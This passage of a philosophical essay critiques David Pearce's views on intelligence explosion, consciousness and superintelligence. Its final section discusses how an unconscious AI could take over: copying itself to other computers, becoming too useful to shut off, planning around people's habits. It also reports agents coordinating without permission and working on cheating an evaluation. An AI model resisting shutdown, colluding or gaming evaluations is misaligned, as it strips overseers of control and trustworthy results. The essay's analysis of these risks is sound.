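Multiplying these numbers gives an expected gain of 3 or 4 IQ points. *Embryo selection*, an online analysis based on the genetics of 2016 and 2017, estimated a gain of about 3 points with the best score then available. It estimated that better scores of this kind could raise the gain to at most about 9 points.

If each generation took 25 years and gained 9 IQ points, a line of descendants would need about 280 years to gain 100 points. At 3 points per generation, it would need more than 800 years. These estimates are consistent with Pearce's own "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", although IQ means little that far above the present range and the gains would probably shrink as parents used up the useful genetic variants. Laboratories might one day breed several generations in a dish by turning embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm, but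 the resulting child would still need about two decades to become a scientist.

### The argument from speed

Good's argument doesn't specify how fast an intelligence explosion would be, but Yudkowsky and MIRI expect a fast one. Pearce (2020) gives their reasons in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*. Computers can carry out many more sequential steps than brains can in the same time, and software can copy and edit itself quickly. Proposed times for the take-off to superintelligence range from months to minutes. Pearce had already conceded most of these advantages in 2012, and added that programmers can easily test and debug software. They can also restore yesterday's version if today's fails, which a biohacker can't do with a brain.

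A simple model shows how much the length of a cycle matters. Suppose every revision adds 1% to a mind's ability, whatever the route.

| Route | Time per revision | Revisions in 25 years | Ability after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo editing | 25 years | 1 | 1.01 times the start |
| Adult self-editing | 1 year | 25 | 1.28 times |
| Software | 1 month | 300 | 19.8 times |

The model's assumed intervals favor the biohacker, who has only a year to make each edit, recover and find out whether it helped, while software gets a month for revisions that engineers can make in weeks. Even so, each yearly edit would have to add almost 13% to match software's monthly 1% gains. The model's weakest assumption is that the gain stays at 1%, since either route could run out of easy improvements.

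Self-improving software has already stalled. *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of an online book that argues for the machine route, discusses Eurisko, an early program that could rewrite some of its own problem-solving rules. Eurisko improved a little and used those improvements to make a few more, but it was too weak for its gains to keep leading to others. Programmers therefore have to improve an AI themselves until its own improvements are big enough to lead to more.

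In 2012 this threshold favoured Pearce's side, because human scientists could already do research and computers were far from being able to. Biohackers would therefore have started above the threshold, but that advantage has since largely disappeared.

### Would AI improve itself first?

Pearce's loop needs AI that can predict how a change in the genome will affect a mind. Such a system could probably also improve software, which is easier because engineers can inspect all the code and often see the results within hours. The AI might then improve its own software many times before the first biohacker knew whether an edit had worked.

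Pearce's best defence is that the AI in his loop is narrow. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins very well but can't write code. In 2026 Pearce asked on HedWeb whether AI could similarly predict which combinations of genes produce lifelong bliss, and answered "I believe so". But AlphaFold's makers trained it on a large collection of known protein structures, and nobody has a similar collection of edited human genomes matched with the lives that followed. Assembling one would take lifetimes. Narrow AI for designing genomes also wouldn't stop other people from building general AI.

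AI companies have pursued general intelligence. Their language models can already write software, including code for building and testing other AI systems, so AI has begun to help improve AI. No human has yet used a genetic enhancement to design a better one. A shortage of chips could still slow AI's self-improvement, because training new models takes a great deal of computing power.

Pearce would reply that such machines still fall short of full-spectrum superintelligence, because he thinks digital computers can't be conscious. That changes what counts as reaching superintelligence, but it doesn't speed up human enhancement.

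### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil takes a position between Pearce's and MIRI's. In Pearce's account, Kurzweil expects people to first join their minds to AI through brain implants. He then expects that by about the middle of this century they will understand how the brain works and begin to scan and upload themselves, until the distinction between biological and non-biological machines disappears.

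Pearce accepts implants but rejects uploading. His 2012 chapter describes people carrying "narrow-spectrum" digital superintelligence on chips in their bodies, and he expected "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis". A merger would let humans share software's speed, which partly answers the argument from cycle times.

Only the machine half of the merged mind would improve quickly, though. Pearce himself notes on HedWeb that the chess program Stockfish beats every human. A player with Stockfish in an implant would do best to play whatever move it suggested, so the player's own brain would contribute nothing. If AI became that much better than people at research, the same could happen to a merged scientist.

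### The danger from unreformed humans

In the 2012 chapter, Pearce argues that the greatest threat to the future of sentient life comes from "conserving human nature in its present guise", not from runaway AI. Humans, mostly men, killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and humans spend over a trillion dollars a year on weapons. He thinks evolution left people with a tendency to harm outsiders, and that it is reckless to keep that tendency in an age of nuclear and biological weapons.

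These figures show that humans are dangerous, but not that they are more dangerous than a superintelligence, since nobody had built one to compare. The two threats also overlap, because rivalry between governments or companies could lead them to build AI carelessly.

Pearce's remedies are biological. He considers raising levels of oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust, but notes that it can make people more hostile to outsiders and would leave trusting people open to exploitation. He prefers giving everyone a form of mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people feel the pain they see in others. He calls timescale the "biggest problem" with these proposals and expects centuries of political compromises. If MIRI is even roughly right about how quickly AI will advance, these changes would come far too late to affect how people build it.

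His plan also adds to the danger he describes. He thinks idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, and gives the example of compassionate negative utilitarians who know how to make bioweapons. Yet he predicts that do-it-yourself gene-editing kits, which would be available to those idealists too, will become trivially cheap, and he says that getting round official control is "the point of biohacking".

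### Pearce's changed timetable

By 2020 Pearce had written that if an intelligence explosion was as close as some theorists claimed, people were unlikely to accept a radical rise in their hedonic set-points before it happened.

Pearce told Joy in May 2025 that the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, had "blindsided" him along with everyone else. He still expected suffering to last for at least several more centuries, partly because the "reproductive revolution" had stalled after the scandal over He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who created the first gene-edited babies.

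In 2026 he was less sure. On HedWeb he said AI had "completely blindsided" him, and asked whether "abolitionist AI" might end suffering this century instead of over the hundreds of years he had predicted in 1995. He now thinks the technical obstacles are far less daunting than they seemed then, but fears that social and political obstacles make the hope utopian. Faster AI does little about those, since parents and governments may still be unwilling to use the genomes it designs.

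Along with his timetable, Pearce changed the role he gives AI. In 2012 he wrote that biological humanity would be the "driving force" of the intelligence explosion and would use narrow AI as a tool. In 2026 he wanted people to hand over "as much as possible" of the work of ending suffering to AI, including machine superintelligence, because, unlike him, it would not be prone to despair.

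## Does superintelligence need consciousness, and would it care about suffering?

Pearce would give machines much of the work of ending suffering, yet he denies that a digital computer could ever be what he calls a full-spectrum superintelligence. He means a mind that surpasses humans both in formal reasoning and in understanding conscious experience. In his 2012 chapter, Pearce lists six abilities it would need:

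1. It joins separate features into whole objects and runs a live model of its surroundings.
2. It has a self, or something that does the same job, so that there is someone there to be intelligent.
3. It can take the perspective of other minds.
4. It can tell what matters from what is trivial.
5. It can explore and reason about many kinds of consciousness, including dreams, drug states and senses that humans lack, such as a bat's echolocation.
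6. It has the mathematical, verbal and rule-following intelligence that IQ tests measure.

Pearce thinks faster computers clearly help only with the sixth item on his list. He calls the list provisional, and others may reject it as a definition of intelligence. He notes that "intelligence" commonly means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A machine could be superintelligent in that sense without having a self or knowing what a dream is like.

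### The binding argument

When someone watches a red ball roll past, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and movement, but the person sees one ball. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this joining of features phenomenal binding. Rare brain disorders show how much people depend on it. Patients with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and patients with akinetopsia cannot see motion.

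Pearce builds his case against digital minds on binding. He explains it most plainly in an interview, *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* by Vinding and Pearce (2021). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Experience is unified.
2. Separate parts that only exchange signals cannot produce that unity, however many there are or however fast they work.
3. Brains do produce it, so they must use something other than signals between separate neurons. Pearce proposes quantum superposition.
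4. Digital computers cannot do the same, because they work only if their 1s and 0s stay separate.
5. Digital computers therefore have no minds. Nobody could upload a mind into one, and it could never master the subjective side of the mind.

A quantum system in superposition is in a combination of several possible states, and physicists treat the combination as a single state. This appeals to Pearce because he wants a physical state that is a whole and not just a collection of parts.

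He supports the second premise with a thought experiment. If we replaced every 1 and 0 in a computer with a tiny "pixel" of experience and ran the program as before, the pixels would still be separate, so nobody would see the whole picture. Similarly, he thinks the population of China would not become one giant mind if everyone exchanged messages.

The argument also relies on Pearce's unusual metaphysics. He is a physicalist, so he thinks physics describes everything that exists, but he conjectures that what it describes is made of experience. Feeling would then be everywhere, and only its unity in brains would need explaining. Without this conjecture, the third premise explains much less, because even if a superposition is a single state, that alone is no reason to think it feels like anything.

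### Could ordinary neurons produce a unified mind?

Functionalists reject the second premise. They can say it is enough that the brain makes the ball's colour, shape and movement available together for speech, memory and action.

Global workspace theory is a detailed version of this idea. It holds that the mind has many specialised processes that work largely on their own, and that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among them. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026) points out that the theory might explain unity if there is only one workspace, since everything in it would be present together.

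Pearce would say that this describes what unity does but not how it arises. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, he considers another functionalist argument: nothing in a computer's processor looks like the hero of a video game, so nothing in the brain need look like a unified experience. He replies that the screen shows only separate pixels, which the player's mind joins. This is true of the game, but it doesn't show that the player's brain needs quantum effects to join them.

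The second premise therefore rests mostly on a strong intuition. Nobody has explained how signals between neurons produce a single point of view. But people once found it just as hard to believe that lifeless molecules could make a living thing. Pearce accepts that chemistry explains life, so he would need to show why consciousness is different.

Schwitzgebel doesn't think global workspace theory settles the matter either. The theory may be correct for humans and other vertebrates, but he sees no way to show that it holds for every possible mind. Octopuses spread much of their processing through their bodies, and many AI systems are similarly decentralised. The simplest version of the theory also implies that engineers could easily build a conscious machine from a few input and output modules, a memory and a central hub. Anyone who doubts that such a machine would be conscious has a reason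 to doubt the theory. His argument leaves open whether AI could be conscious, which is a problem for people who are sure that computers could be and for Pearce, who is nearly sure they could not.

### How long could a quantum state last in the brain?

The best-known objection to the third premise comes from the physicist Max Tegmark. Contact with the surroundings destroys the visible effects of a superposition, a process called decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), Tegmark calculated how fast this happens in the brain. For a neuron to be in a superposition of firing and resting, about a million sodium ions would each have to be in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to destroy an ion's superposition.

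Tegmark estimated that superpositions in the brain last between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻²⁰ seconds. The brain processes he compared them with take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer. He concluded that the parts of the brain involved in thought behave classically, without useful quantum effects.

Pearce's 2012 chapter cites only a decoherence time of 10⁻¹³ seconds, the end of the range more favorable to his theory. The review *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) gives Tegmark's results as 10⁻¹³ seconds for the microtubules of the Hameroff/Penrose model and 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a firing neuron. Pearce's theory is about superpositions of neurons, so the shorter time is more relevant.

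Pearce accepts these lifetimes, which is unusual for a defender of quantum minds, and rejects only the conclusion. He compares the mind to a film, which viewers see as continuous movement at 24 frames per second. He suggests that the brain runs at 10¹³ frames per second or more, and that each frame is a separate quantum state. In his view, signals from the eyes arrive at ordinary speed and select which frames occur. He doesn't claim that people notice or react to anything as quickly as the frames change.

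This makes the theory consistent with Tegmark's numbers but creates new difficulties. Light travels only 0.03 millimetres in 10⁻¹³ seconds, and much less than the width of an atom in 10⁻²⁰ seconds. The neurons that respond to colour and movement can be centimetres apart. No signal could link them within one frame, so any quantum link would have to exist beforehand and survive for longer than Tegmark's numbers allow.

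Superposition may also be the wrong kind of unity. It combines alternative states, such as a neuron firing and the same neuron resting. But to see a red ball rolling, the brain must combine states that occur together, such as colour neurons and movement neurons both firing. Pearce hasn't shown how the first kind of combination could produce the second. Even if separate classical neurons can't produce a unified mind, it doesn't follow that quantum superposition can.

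### An experiment nobody has run

Pearce proposes a test that could prove him wrong. Scientists would grow a network of living neurons in a dish, train it to recognise different inputs, and record which neurons fire together when it recognises each one. Then they would look for quantum interference among the neurons.

Physicists detect interference in molecules by sending them through a series of gratings. If each molecule travels as a wave spread across several openings, the molecules arrive in a pattern of bands that ordinary particles would not make. Pearce wants a far more sensitive descendant of this technique, and he sees three possible results:

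- There is no interference, or the quantum equations break down. His theory is then false.
- There is interference, but it has nothing to do with what the network has recognised. His theory is false in this case too.
- The interference involves exactly the neurons that fire together when the network recognises an object. This is the "perfect structural match" he predicts.

A match would be remarkable, because the standard account of the brain gives no reason to expect one. But it wouldn't prove that the quantum state was conscious, since the instruments would detect only interference.

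Nobody has run the test, and Pearce describes the last step as beyond present techniques. *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues, 2025) shows how far off that step is. The team observed interference in sodium particles about 8 nanometres wide, most of which contained more than 7,000 atoms. The particles formed in gas at about -196°C, then flew through a vacuum past three gratings made of laser light. Each weighed about as much as a large protein, but the team says repeating this with large biological particles still needs significant advances. A working network of neurons is warm and wet, and nobody can send one through a vacuum like this. A physics paper from July 2026, *On the Classical Limit of Quantum Mechanics*, still cites the sodium experiment as the field's recent advance.

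Other researchers are looking for quantum effects in fruit flies and in lentil-sized clusters of human brain cells, according to Scientific American's *Experiments Prepare to Test Whether Consciousness Arises from Quantum Weirdness*. That work could show whether quantum mechanics matters to neurons, but it isn't the test Pearce proposed. Pearce uses "digital zombie" to mean a computer that behaves intelligently but experiences nothing. In slides for a Berkeley conference, *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, Pearce (2026) told his audience to believe him about digital zombies only if and when his proposed experiment succeeds.

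### How Pearce differs from Penrose and Hameroff

Pearce's model differs from the Hameroff/Penrose model, though the two are easily confused. Penrose and Hameroff think superpositions in the brain collapse through a physical process that standard quantum mechanics doesn't include, and they connect consciousness with that collapse. Pearce adds no new physics and thinks superpositions never collapse. His experiment could help decide between the two models, because he says the Hameroff/Penrose model predicts the first of his three results.

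They also need quantum states to last much longer than Tegmark estimates. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, a reply defending their model, revises his estimates upward, to lifetimes long enough to matter to the brain.

Penrose and Hameroff emphasise the ability of mathematicians to see truths that no computer could prove. Pearce calls this emphasis unwise, since natural selection can hardly have rewarded such an ability. He thinks quantum binding evolved more than 500 million years ago because it helped animals perceive and move around in the world. But it is hard to see how a quantum state that vanishes long before a neuron can fire would help an animal find food.

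### Uploading and what a computer could know

If the binding argument is right, mind uploading cannot work. A computer might copy everything a person says and does, but there would be no conscious subject to enjoy the immortality. Pearce compares this to replaying one of Garry Kasparov's chess games from the written moves. Someone can replay the game perfectly without knowing how the pieces felt in his hand. Pearce adds that, unlike in chess, the "textures of consciousness" are what matter in a human life.

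He also infers that a digital computer could never understand consciousness. A person born blind can learn all about the physics of light without finding out what red looks like, and Pearce thinks computers are in the same position with every experience. He argues that this is a real intellectual limit because consciousness has effects. People talk and write about their experiences, which would be odd if experience did nothing.

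Language models weaken this argument. They discuss consciousness fluently, though on Pearce's view they have none. He could reasonably reply that they learned to do this from conscious people's writing, but that would still mean a machine can acquire much of what people know about experience without having any experience itself. In 2025 he told Joy that unconscious AI would soon argue for ending suffering more convincingly than he does.

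Pearce's conclusion covers only classical digital computers. He leaves open whether a future quantum computer could have a mind, though he doubts it would feel pleasure or pain. In his slides, *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, he describes the superintelligence he expects as a combination of unconscious AI, brain chips and genetically rewritten biological minds.

### Would a superintelligence want to stop suffering?

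According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The standard example is an AI that values only paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them, killing everyone. Pearce traces the thesis to MIRI's view that value judgements are neither true nor false. But the thesis doesn't depend on this view, because a mind could know that cruelty is objectively wrong and still not care.

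Pearce thinks a mind that fully understood cruelty would have to care about suffering. He takes the badness of pain, such as the pain of a hand on a hot stove, to be part of the pain itself, and he doubts that anyone can meaningfully say "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter". If agony really is bad, its badness is a fact, and a superintelligence that missed it would be ignorant of something important.

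He uses mirror-touch synaesthesia to extend this from one's own pain to other people's. People with the condition feel the pain they see, so they can't hurt others without hurting themselves. A full-spectrum superintelligence would feel the pain of every sentient being in this way, and would respond to suffering anywhere as a person responds to their own burning hand.

Pearce himself raises the obvious objection that some sociopaths seem to understand pain perfectly well. Some score highly on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but they "just don't care." He answers that understanding comes in degrees, and that sociopaths know the pain exists but don't represent what it is like from the inside. He regards this as an intellectual failure as well as a moral one, and thinks ordinary people share it to a lesser extent.

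This answer makes the theory almost impossible to refute. Whenever someone understands pain but isn't moved by it, Pearce can say they haven't fully understood it. If full understanding includes feeling the pain as one's own, a full-spectrum superintelligence might well be kind, but only because he has built the motive into the definition. MIRI worries about machines that are very good at achieving their goals, and such machines could be dangerous without meeting his definition.

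Shared pain doesn't always lead to help. A person who feels a stranger's injury could call an ambulance or look away, and either might stop the feeling. Pearce admits that people with mirror-touch synaesthesia can still act badly because their reasoning is limited, and he expects a superintelligence to overcome this. But a more intelligent mind would also be better at switching off its own empathy. In 2026 he wrote that anyone who truly understood suicidal despair or cluster headaches would go insane, which would give such a mind a good reason to switch its empathy off.

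Pearce's plans for posthumans make the problem worse. Our superintelligent descendants would have no experience below hedonic zero, so they could not feel agony, whether their own or anyone else's. Yet he says that people can doubt the importance of agony only if they don't feel it, and quotes Shakespeare's line "He jests at scars, that never felt a wound". By that standard, these descendants would be poorly equipped to understand any suffering they found elsewhere in the universe. They might remember why their ancestors abolished suffering, but Pearce considers that kind of second-hand knowledge inadequate in a computer.

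Even a superintelligence that cared about all suffering might not be safe for humans. Pearce doubts that it would want "omnivorous killer apes" to survive in their present form. He imagines that it might turn a person into a "blissful smart angel", which many people would count as being killed and replaced.

### Could an unconscious AI still take over?

Pearce's objection to the orthogonality thesis applies only to minds that can feel. He says that if digital computers can't feel, nothing in their nature would lead them to be kind. An unconscious AI could fill the world with matter arranged for the greatest possible bliss or misery without understanding either. Pearce and MIRI therefore largely agree that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals in the machines that AI companies are building.

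Pearce does not think a lack of consciousness makes a machine weak. In 2026 he wrote that he was "very cautious" about setting upper limits on unconscious intelligence, and gave the chess program Stockfish as an example. Human players benefit from perceiving the board as a whole and would struggle if they could see only one piece at a time, but in his view Stockfish wins without any conscious experience.

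Yet in May 2025, when Pearce and Joy discussed Yudkowsky's expectation that AI will soon wipe out life, Pearce predicted "no zombie putsch or paperclip explosion". He said "sadly" because, as a negative utilitarian, he expected centuries more suffering instead.

He had given some reasons in his 2020 essay. A person can switch a computer off at the mains, just as a gunman could kill Einstein in his study. To prevent a shutdown, an AI would need to watch people everywhere and predict what they were about to do, a calculation Pearce thinks is impossible. In 2012 he also argued that unconscious machines would be vulnerable to human cunning because they couldn't read minds.

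None of this requires the AI to be conscious or to make perfect predictions. Pearce points out that you don't need a theory of Fred's mind to predict that he will walk to the bus stop again today. An AI could plan around people's habits in the same way. It could also copy itself to other computers, or become so useful that nobody wanted to switch it off. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that in July 2026 AI agents had coordinated without permission and worked for days on ways to cheat an evaluation. People could see that this conduct was a problem without knowing whether the agents were conscious.

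Pearce's premises don't support his prediction. If they are true, an AI could still take over without knowing what it had done. He came close to admitting this in 2012, when he wrote that it was "probably safest to be agnostic" about whether unconscious robots would ever match human abilities to model the world and other minds. He also warned against underestimating the risks of "zombie infestation".
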